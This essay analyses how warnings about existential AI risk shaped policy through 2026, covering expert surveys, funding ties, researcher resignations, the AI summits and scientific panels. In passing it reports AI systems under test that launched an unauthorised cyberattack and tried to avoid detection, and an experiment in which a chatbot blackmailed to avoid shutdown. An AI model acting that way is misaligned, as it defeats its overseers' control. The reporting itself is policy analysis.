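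Answers to the open question also varied widely. The UCL team sorted 3,718 answers into 50 categories, and the largest, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6 per cent. Existential risk came 16th. The concentration of power accounted for only 3.9 per cent, although the experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey, who rated a list of risks, put it among the most severe. When few people name a risk in answer to an open question, that is weak evidence that they consider it minor.

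The figure for existential risk also depends on how the categories were drawn. Alignment and control (4 per cent), the development of advanced AI (2 per cent) and human disempowerment (1 per cent) were counted separately. Together with existential risk, they account for at most 10.4 per cent of answers, about the same as malicious use. The total could be lower because the percentages for all categories add up to about 137, so many answers must have counted in more than one. Karanam acknowledges that a larger group worried about the control of advanced AI, but some people who mentioned alignment may have been thinking of a chatbot that ignores instructions.

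Questions about probability have the opposite weakness. They raise extinction with people who might never have mentioned it, and someone who has barely considered the matter can still give a number. The two AI Impacts figures show how unstable such numbers are. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the typical answer for loss of control was twice as high. Describing how a disaster might happen probably made it easier to imagine and so seem more likely.

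Both surveys also predate the incidents of 2026, in which AI systems attacked real companies. The surveys suggest that many researchers thought extinction possible, but that it was not usually the first risk they thought of. Hinton and Bengio therefore express a common view when they say the risk deserves attention, but fewer researchers agree when they put it ahead of everything else. A minister who has only seen their names on a letter could easily miss that the second view is less common.

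### Whether the warnings serve the companies

The heads of AI companies may have had selfish reasons to endorse warnings about their own products. A company that calls its technology powerful enough to end civilisation is also advertising that technology. Strict safety rules could burden smaller competitors more than the leading firms, and critics told Politico that effective altruism's funders wanted such rules for that reason. The economist Robin Hanson offered a less cynical explanation, that many effective altruists think a few closely watched companies are safer than many, and so have little desire to make the industry less concentrated.

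The advocates and the companies have been close from the beginning. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that people who wanted to slow AI down have sped it up. That criticism concerns their judgement more than their honesty, but officials may fairly ask why they should trust the strategy of people whose earlier efforts backfired.

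In reply, an Open Philanthropy spokesman said that people in the movement had warned about AI before the current companies existed, and that many of its grantees support strong regulation over the industry's objections. Both points have some merit. MIRI turned to the risk in 2005, when there was no leading AI company that its warnings could have helped. Political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI have since attacked safety advocates as "doomers". They would have little reason to do so if the warnings simply served the industry, although they also say the advocates' preferred rules would favour one company, Anthropic.

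In the UCL survey, researchers in industry mentioned existential risk about as often as those in universities did. This is a little more evidence that the fear is not mainly a sales pitch, since one might expect company researchers to repeat a sales pitch more often. However, the survey provides little information about the executives who make the sales.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was essential and was lobbying against a minor safety provision 15 months later. His stated support for regulation was therefore weak evidence of which rules he would accept. This does not show that the advocates shared his motives, since many of them kept asking for rules after he stopped.

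Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company's safety practices, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he also sees a real risk that many advocates are too close to those companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much. This seems the most convincing form of the criticism, because a safety researcher with friends at Anthropic can be sincere and still hesitate to demand that the government shut the company down.

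### Why the influence faded

By 2025, credible sponsors and money had not given the AI safety community lasting control over policy. Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, compares the United States and China from 2015 to 2024 and argues that competition between them sidelined the community in both. American officials under President Biden were initially receptive to safety regulation, but political divisions, pressure to deregulate and the wish to use AI for strategic advantage pushed it aside. In China, some members of the community held positions in official institutions, and the state supported principles of AI ethics, but its policy prioritized ideological conformity and national security.

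This explanation fits the autonomous weapons talks, where governments agreed to discuss a risk for years but the strongest military powers resisted binding limits. Scientists can warn about a technology without asking anyone to give up an advantage, but a government asked to pause can reply that its rival will not stop. A scientist with a Turing Award may help to show that a danger is real, but cannot guarantee that China or the United States will keep an agreement.

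Competition cannot be the whole explanation, however. The two countries were still competing in 2026, and official attention to extinction risk rose again.

### The resignations of 2026

The revival began when AI systems that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face. Officials could investigate these incidents. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI.

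On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted a series of messages on X. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the post, in which Coxon accuses both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that can improve itself.

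Two people still working at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that concern was greater among more senior employees. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), but he also published a plan to keep building.

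Another researcher, Benton, had already left Anthropic to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that the public cannot support restraint while only the companies know what their newest systems can do. Benton also calls for more reporting of accidents and near misses, minimum standards for safety plans and outside checks on whether companies meet them.

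Bengio addressed the UN Security Council that month. He began *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* with what the AI systems had done, including their attempts to avoid detection, before turning to what might come. On 8 October he asked safety-minded staff to consider leaving the leading companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety work there does too little to slow a dangerous race, partly because it can conflict with the aim of releasing the next model.

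Days later, Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator and for companies to disclose AI security breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The famous names were the same as in May 2023, but this time they made specific demands and had recent incidents to support them.

### Whether leaving makes a warning more believable

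Resigning can show that a person means what they say. Suppose that half of the company researchers who publicly warn about AI sincerely believe the warning, and that one in ten of the sincere ones would give up their job over it, compared with one in a hundred of the others. A resignation then raises the probability that a researcher is sincere from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent. These figures are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever leaving is a sacrifice that sincere people are more willing to make.

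Researchers who resign from an AI company may give up a lot of money. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so a well-paid researcher there had good reason to stay. Someone who already owns valuable shares, or has another job waiting, gives up less. Researchers who leave can also acquire new financial or professional interests. Bengio, who asks researchers to leave, runs LawZero, a nonprofit that hopes to recruit them. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

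Sincerity is also only part of credibility. A person can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief, and a resignation adds no evidence about whether AI will escape control. People who resign may also know less over time, since they no longer see the latest systems. Bengio concedes that staff who stay have far more information and resources than the public.

Comparing two resignations gives some evidence of what audiences respond to. Jan Leike led a safety team at OpenAI and publicly criticised the company when he left in 2024. Coxon was less senior, yet Coxon's posts drew 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's. Resigning cannot explain the difference, since both did, and rank would have favoured Leike. The cyberattack on Hugging Face and the support of serving colleagues are more plausible explanations. However, view counts only measure reach, and many viewers may not have believed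 the message.

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) attributes Coxon's effect on lawmakers to Hubinger's confirmation. By contrast, it says, Congress ignored the departures of Hinton, Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Within days, Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were backing a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that pose catastrophic risks. Cruz had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI.

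Coxon probably did not cause the bill, because senators from opposing parties rarely agree on a complicated text in four days. They had probably been working on it already, and the resignation may have persuaded them to announce it or helped them win support. The claim that Congress ignored earlier warnings is also too strong. More than 60 senators attended private forums on AI in 2023, although these produced a framework and no law. In Kingdon's terms, the subject was already on the official agenda. If the resignation made a difference, it probably moved the subject closer to a decision.

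The Hugging Face incident had made an impression on focus groups in August, before Coxon resigned. Coxon may have reached people when they would have listened to almost any insider.

Hubinger's role points to a problem with Bengio's advice. The people who made Coxon's claims hard to dismiss still worked at the company, so they knew what it was doing in September 2026 and had something to lose by admitting it. If every worried researcher left, nobody inside could confirm the next whistleblower's story, and the company could more easily describe that whistleblower as disgruntled or out of date.

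Audiences may also misjudge what a former employee knows. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced Coxon as a former safety researcher, although Coxon's own post described work on pretraining. Someone who trains powerful models can speak with authority about how fast they are improving, but viewers may also have credited Coxon with expertise in making AI safe, which is a different job.

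### Paying for a wider audience

Before the resignations, some advocates had already begun to appeal to the public. They had first spent years focused on elite institutions, the reverse of the "outside initiative" route, in which the public comes first. By the time they turned to a mass audience, they had allies in government and famous supporters, but the public still ranked extinction below worries such as jobs.

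ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, reached few people on its own. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, all the videos on its YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 received just over 8,000 views. But one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator reached 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the popular science series *SciShow* reached 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has paid for 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on such work. In Berkeley, an eight-week fellowship for experienced creators required them to devote 60 per cent of their content to AI's effects on society.

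These payments buy access to an audience that already trusts the person being paid. Viewers who have watched a science presenter for years may listen to a warning that would sound absurd from an unknown campaign group. Payment could also damage that trust if viewers come to think the presenter will endorse anything for money, and it gives critics another funding tie to object to.

Video audiences also reward drama. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, described one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being switched off. The video drew few viewers until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. An official who traces such a claim back to the paper may find that the experiment was much more artificial than the title suggests, and may trust the next warning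 less.

The wider audience includes allies whom scientists' letters did not attract. The conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Senator Bernie Sanders all endorsed a declaration that demanded human control of AI and accountable companies. Labour unions signed it too. Many of these allies do not share the fear of extinction, so they widen support for regulation more than they add credibility to that fear. The alliance may also weaken the charge that concern about AI is the project of a few rich donors.

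Merve Hickok leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI. She worries that the money on both sides has polarised the field, so that policymakers treat AI safety as a cause to embrace or resist.

Creators do not necessarily adopt their sponsors' views. Hank Green, who made the sponsored video for ControlAI, has also interviewed people on different sides of the debate without sponsorship. He says he takes all their views seriously, but leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe that AI would kill everyone.

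## How summits and official scientific panels select risks

Rishi Sunak's announcement in June 2023 gave people worried about extreme AI risks a summit, but left open which risks governments would discuss there. His officials still had to define the subject, choose the guests, find scientists to report on the evidence and negotiate a declaration that other governments would sign. Some risks dropped out at each stage, often before anyone outside government had seen a draft.

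### Choosing the subject and the guests

British officials limited the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available. They chose two dangers: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), acknowledged that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation also mattered, but left them to existing international bodies and each country's own policies.

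It was reasonable for Britain to leave other harms from AI to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Council of Europe, which were already working on them. But a prime minister's summit attracts far more attention than an OECD working group, so the harms left out of the summit also got less publicity.

The UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the summit, narrowed the subject again by leaving out powerful single-task AI systems. A model that only designs proteins would be excluded, even if it could help somebody make a weapon. American officials took that danger seriously. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that President Biden had just set a stricter reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

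The summit had room for about 100 people. The organisers wanted a small number of countries, companies, academics and civil society representatives "who have already done thinking in this area". Choosing such people makes sense for a two-day meeting, but it favours groups that have worked on the chosen subject for years. Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in the preparations, said the only companies invited would be those "building the most powerful models", so that the summit could scrutinise them (UKTN, 2023).

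The UK government's list of confirmed attendees contains 27 foreign governments, 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and industry bodies, and seven international organisations. The organisers evidently applied Clifford's rule loosely, because the list includes Sony, the data company Palantir and the trade association techUK. It also includes the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, as well as critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. No trade union is listed, which is unsurprising because officials had already set automation aside. According to CSIS, most of the civil society groups that came to London for the summit were not invited and met at the British Library instead.

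The guest list also affected which risks delegates discussed. Britain invited China, which made any agreement more significant but some topics more awkward. CSIS observed that delegates discussed cyberattacks by criminals and other non-state groups, whereas many specialists in Washington worried about attacks by China itself. A risk can therefore be left off the agenda because a government responsible for it is attending.

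Kamala Harris, then US vice president, challenged the summit's choice of subject in a speech at the American embassy on the first day. She described an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Harris had the rank to get the point reported, which most of the groups at the British Library did not. But the summit's priorities did not change. In its statement as chair, the UK government recorded substantive discussion of wider social effects, but the dangers it called "particularly pressing" were misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability.

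Castro, in *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration’s Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*, accused governments at the summit of legitimising a speculative belief. The declaration is more cautious than that suggests. Its signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction or existential risk. Castro also suggested that Britain chose extreme risk because it could lead on that subject, whereas it could not match the United States, China or the European Union (EU) in money or market size. That motive has little to do with scientists' credibility.

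### Four hosts and four lists of risks

Three more summits followed, each with a different host and emphasis.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's theme | Safety of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Open, inclusive and ethical AI | AI's "impact", especially access, growth and skills |
| Attendance | 27 foreign governments, 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and industry bodies, 7 international organisations | Leaders' session: 10 countries, the EU, international organisations and 11 private-sector bodies | – | More than 100 countries and hundreds of thousands of people |
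| Main risks in the declaration | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation; also bias and privacy | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that evades human oversight, environmental damage | Market concentration, unequal access, environmental damage | Demand for energy and resources, "potential security aspects" |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
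| Major powers that did not sign | None | China | United States, United Kingdom | None |

South Korea, which co-hosted the second summit with Britain, added innovation and inclusion to the goals, as The Korea Times (2024) reported. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the summit texts, including a ministers' statement that still addressed safety and described the dangers more precisely than the Bletchley Declaration had. Ministers warned of AI that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and of AI that could escape oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also hoped to propose thresholds for "severe" risk before the Paris summit.

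This precision may have led to a smaller coalition. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement. China's reasons are unclear, and the leaders' declaration had few signatories partly because few leaders took part in the session.

The Paris summit shifted attention to openness and the environment. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that signatories warned against "market concentration" and set up an observatory, led by the International Energy Agency, to track AI's energy use. The warning about market concentration is the closest any of the four declarations came to concentration of power, which Saeri and colleagues' experts ranked highly. Market concentration is a narrower concern, because a government could use AI to entrench itself even if the AI market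 were perfectly competitive. The United States refused to sign the declaration, warning that regulation could hold back innovation. Britain, which had started the summit series 15 months earlier, also refused.

The New Delhi summit declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), hardly mentions danger. It does not contain the word "risk", which appears more than a dozen times in the Bletchley declaration. One sentence seems to be a weaker version of a sentence from Bletchley, where governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of AI's potential risks. In New Delhi, they agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Most of the text concerns cheaper access to AI, economic growth, scientific research and training, and it repeatedly describes the summit's projects as voluntary.

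Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) lists job losses, online abuse and the power consumption of data centres among the summit's main topics. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports attendees' worries about concentrated power. Of these issues, only energy use became an explicit concern in the declaration. Governments agreed to retrain workers without mentioning that they might lose their jobs to AI, and The Tribune's *India’s AI ambition faces structural limits* called labour the summit's "most consequential silence". JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* reports objections that the summit produced no binding protection for human rights, in a country where biased systems could particularly harm migrants and other groups that already face discrimination.

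The scientific advice changed much less than the declarations did. Yoshua Bengio led the same international review of the evidence for the Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits. Governments dropped misuse and loss of control from their New Delhi declaration, although the edition of the review issued shortly before that summit still covered both risks and drew on stronger evidence for them than before. Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Evidence had also grown that attackers were using AI in real cyber operations.

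India's priorities are the obvious explanation. Months before the summit, Atlantic Council (2025) noted that India had replaced "safety" in its name with "impact", and Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much* warned that the programme's breadth made concrete results unlikely. For a country with little frontier AI of its own, being left without the technology may be a more pressing danger than losing control of it.

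But India also needed other governments to sign. The United States, which had rejected the Paris text, signed this one, as did China. A declaration that 90 governments will accept is likely to be vaguer than one negotiated by 28. With only four summits, we cannot tell how much of the change came from the host's own views and how much from its guesses about what the United States and other governments would sign.

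Scheduling can affect who attends a summit. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes a participant who found Chinese participation in New Delhi "almost nonexistent" because the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year. Fewer Chinese scientists therefore spoke there, for reasons unrelated to their standing.

### Who writes the official science

Britain commissioned a "State of the Science" report at the Bletchley summit, and a minister told the UK Parliament that Bengio would lead it. The report became the International AI Safety Report. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a forum for governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

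| | International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| How members are chosen | Bengio chairs a team of more than 30 writers. Over 30 governments and international organisations nominate advisers | The UN secretary-general proposes 40 experts after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who decides what the report says | The chair and writers. The governments' nominees only comment | The panel's members |
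| Mandate | To review the evidence on general-purpose AI, without recommending policies | To assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military, without prescribing policies |
| Risks covered | Crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, jobs, human autonomy | A wider remit. Its co-chairs have stressed disinformation, deceptive AI and catastrophic harm |

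The 2026 edition of the safety report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers fewer risks than the 2025 edition, which also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. It focuses on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI because these are the most uncertain, and because the UN panel could cover the rest. According to the report, careful analysis is most useful where evidence is thin, so a lack of evidence does not explain why bias was left out.

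Bengio and colleagues explain this focus by quoting the Bletchley Declaration's statement that particular safety risks arise at the frontier. British officials chose that subject in 2023, diplomats wrote it into the declaration, and scientists cited the declaration in 2026 when deciding what to review. A minister may reasonably read the report as the scientists' own view of what matters, although the original choice of subject was partly political.

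Governments can also read their own concerns into the science. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists labour markets, human autonomy and the concentration of power among the subjects it covers. The contents list has chapters on the first two but none on the concentration of power.

Bengio is also one of the UN panel's two co-chairs. This looks like the cumulative advantage that Asatani and colleagues found in citations. His Turing Award and experience of running this kind of review made him an obvious candidate. But if he misjudges a risk, both bodies may make the same mistake, and a government that consults both will have advice that is less independent than it thinks.

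The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, has different priorities. Before the July 2026 Geneva talks, Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) included interviews with both co-chairs and with the two ambassadors who chaired the Dialogue.

Ressa warned of an "information Armageddon" in which voters cannot tell fact from fiction. Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia said two countries have nearly all the frontier developers, and Egriselda López of El Salvador said poorer countries still struggle with basic connectivity. Each stressed a risk close to their own work or country. This suggests that the choice of chairs affects which risks get publicity, although a news interview is weak evidence of what a report will include.

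### Credible to scientists, acceptable to states

David Cash and colleagues warned that efforts to make advice more credible can make it less legitimate, and the two bodies have balanced credibility and legitimacy differently. The safety report's writers have full control of the text, so governments cannot delete an inconvenient finding. Companies and civil society groups, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Ada Lovelace Institute, comment on drafts. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, who is much more sceptical about superintelligence. These arrangements should make the report more credible to other scientists.

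A government with little part in the work on the International AI Safety Report has less reason to feel bound by it and can more easily dismiss it as somebody else's opinion. Nearly all the writers with a listed employer work in Europe or North America. The secretariat's staff come from Britain's AI Security Institute and from Mila, the Quebec institute to which the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, belongs. The report's list of governments and organisations that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States.

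The UN panel has a stronger claim to speak for everyone because nearly every country has a vote on its membership. The General Assembly's rules allow no more than two members of the same nationality, so Americans can hold at most 5 per cent of the seats. By comparison, 43 per cent of the papers in Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger's data have a US-based author. Where authors work may not match their nationality, and citations measure expertise poorly, but the gap shows how far a panel chosen by states can differ from one chosen by scientific reputation. The rule should also help researchers from countries whose work foreign officials seldom cite.

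Unlike the two AI bodies, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change handles the same problem by having governments approve its summaries line by line. This makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later, but it also gives every government a chance to soften them.

The Global Dialogue tests legitimacy on a larger scale. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), by Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, reports that 170 countries took part in Geneva. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that this breadth gives the forum its authority but also creates its main difficulty, because substantial agreement becomes harder as more countries take part.

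The protection of children was among the subjects that stood out in the co-chairs' 18-page summary, perhaps because hardly any government would object to it. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that messages about children were among the most compelling to the American public, so a risk can gain prominence in such a forum without much help from eminent scientists. Loss of control is a harder subject for 170 governments, most of which have no frontier developers to regulate.

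Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also complain that the UN panel's findings have no formal route into the negotiations. The panel presented its first assessment in Geneva, and the next session is in New York in May 2027, but scientists and diplomats work on separate tracks. The scientists have the standing that campaigners lack, yet for now they depend on individual diplomats choosing to use their work. In *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), DFRLab hoped that the UN process would supply the accountability missing from the New Delhi principles. That will be difficult if the diplomats have no settled way to use the panel's evidence.

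### What three governments did with the warnings

Governments may hear the same scientists and still act differently. The French think tank Ifri (2025) divides AI governance among three "blocs": the United States, China and the EU.

American policy changed with the president. Under Biden, the United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul. Under Donald Trump, it refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi, where the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Signing was consistent with that position because the New Delhi text asked for so little. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, American officials also used the summit to promote new ways of financing exports of American AI. They treated AI mainly as a contest with China, in which a safety rule looks like a handicap unless China accepts it too.

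Trump's language on AI risk shifted back and forth in autumn 2026. On 14 September, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). By early November he had said he did not mind "guardrails", so long as they did not put the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

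Trump became more willing to admit a danger but still opposed strict rules. Putting an intelligence chief in charge also made the subject a national security matter, where civil rights lawyers and labour economists have less obvious standing. The change of tone is hard to attribute to scientists, because Hinton and Bengio had been giving much the same warning since 2023, while the incidents at AI companies, the resignations and the approaching midterm elections were new.

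China has taken part in most of these processes. It signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, and nominated an adviser to the safety report. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models were beginning to slip out of human control, and that rapidly self-improving AI might endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thought no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

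The journal's standing matters more here than the author's. Its editors answer to the Party leadership, so publication suggests that officials can now raise the danger without political risk. Similarly, small campaign groups could take up autonomous weapons more safely once Human Rights Watch had done so. Publication does not commit the government to a policy, and the essay may have followed a decision already made, since China's economic planning agency had promised on 3 November to speed up AI legislation and write new safety standards (ifeng, *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*). Kalish found that security and ideological conformity had shaped earlier Chinese policy more than the AI safety community had.

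The EU turned risks into legal categories. Its AI Act sorts most AI systems by what people use them for:

- The Act bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring.
- High-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, carry duties on testing, records and human oversight.
- Chatbots and some AI-generated content carry a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI.
- Other uses, such as spam filters, carry few or no new duties.

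The Act treats general-purpose models separately. It classes the most capable as posing "systemic risk" and requires their makers to assess and reduce dangers to health, security, rights and society as a whole. A model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The European Commission proposed the first version of the EU AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT and the 2023 open letters on AI risk, so neither can explain the original risk categories. Legislators added the rules on general-purpose models later, amid heavy lobbying. A risk is easiest to cover under the Act if lawyers can tie it to a product and a responsible company. Discrimination in hiring is therefore easier to cover than the slow concentration of power among many companies.

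Writing a risk into law also does not guarantee quick action. The EU's duties on makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed those on high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The EU therefore delayed many of its protections against present-day harms, even though it had recognised those harms first.

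### Whether repeated declarations wear out the warning

The philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks all this activity does damage. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, he argues that when governments issue more declarations without more enforcement, each one has less influence on what anyone does, just as each banknote buys less when a central bank prints more notes but the economy produces no more goods.

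Floridi compares AI warnings to those of the boy who cried wolf, except that he thinks the AI warnings are true. In his version, the villagers stop responding because they have learned that nothing happens after an alarm. Companies and officials who follow the subject closely conclude that they can ignore the next declaration. Voters who follow it less closely may instead conclude that somebody is dealing with the problem, and so put less pressure on governments to pass real laws.

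In Floridi's account, some non-binding texts lead towards law, as decades of data protection guidelines led to Europe's privacy regulation. He offers four signs of such a text: a date for reviewing it, a timetable for a binding text, duties for named actors, and some form of monitoring. He concludes that all four summit declarations lack these signs and mainly take the place of law.

That judgement seems too harsh on the Seoul summit. The UK government announced that ministers had set themselves a deadline for proposing risk thresholds, and that 16 named companies had agreed to define the point at which a model would be too dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated such safety frameworks in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of them into law. The summit may not deserve all the credit, since Anthropic had published a framework before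 the Bletchley summit. A speaker in a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment also counts the national AI safety institutes, the UN panel and companies' testing as real but incomplete achievements of the summits.

The Bletchley signatories warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the preamble to the EU's AI Act, a binding law, repeats the phrase. Floridi says that evidence of declarations making binding agreements more likely would disprove the argument. This example isn't such evidence, because the EU was going to pass the Act anyway, but it does show that a declaration can affect which risks a law mentions.

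Floridi's evidence is mostly indirect. Experiments by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, and later work on tornado and cybersecurity alerts, found that people pay less attention after repeated warnings with no consequences. In those cases the danger usually never arrived, whereas Floridi's argument concerns real dangers that governments fail to deal with, and people might respond to those quite differently. His other main example is the technology industry's voluntary codes between 2004 and 2019, which he considers almost useless. But binding European laws followed them, so legislators evidently had not lost interest after years of empty promises.

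The summits also fit the pattern of crying wolf poorly, because governments did not keep repeating the alarm. They made it more specific in Seoul and had almost dropped it by New Delhi. Free Malaysia Today reports that analysts expected little from New Delhi partly because of the vague promises at earlier summits, which is consistent with Floridi's view. A new American president and a host with other priorities explain the weaker text at least as well. The evidence better supports a more modest complaint, that governments easily agree on general words. *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations* (Qiu and Cheng, 2026) examined 47 international documents and found a shared commitment to safety, fairness and human-centred AI.

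Trump at first dismissed the warnings of September 2026, but senators from both parties backed a bill within days, which suggests that earlier declarations had not seriously weakened later warnings. The senators were responding to named companies and recent incidents, however, so fatigue with general statements may still exist. Nobody appears to have measured it. A researcher could start by asking the officials who drafted all four declarations whether they took a warning from Bengio's team less seriously in 2026 than in 2023.

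## How companies and civil society groups gain a hearing

Companies depend less on summit invitations than other groups do, because officials meet them all year round. To learn how this contact affects American policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. These channels of industry influence came up most often:

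| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering officials towards some problems and remedies and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, briefings and trade associations |
| Influence on academia | 10 | Funding laboratories and professorships, sharing computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding awkward facts and publicising favourable ones |
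| Status | 7 | Using the prestige of executives and engineers |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Shaping the coverage that officials read |

The interviewer showed each expert a list of possible channels, which probably raised the counts. The counts measure how many experts recognised a channel, not how much it changed policy.

Much of this agenda-setting draws attention away from particular risks. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that talk of generated text and images leads people to ignore police, military and surveillance uses of AI. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about engineering details, where they have more data than anyone else. Companies also tell officials that regulation would let China take the lead.

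Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy and turned it against the public interest. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about rules that keep competitors out. Only three discussed competition, which critics often suspect is the motive behind companies' warnings of extinction.

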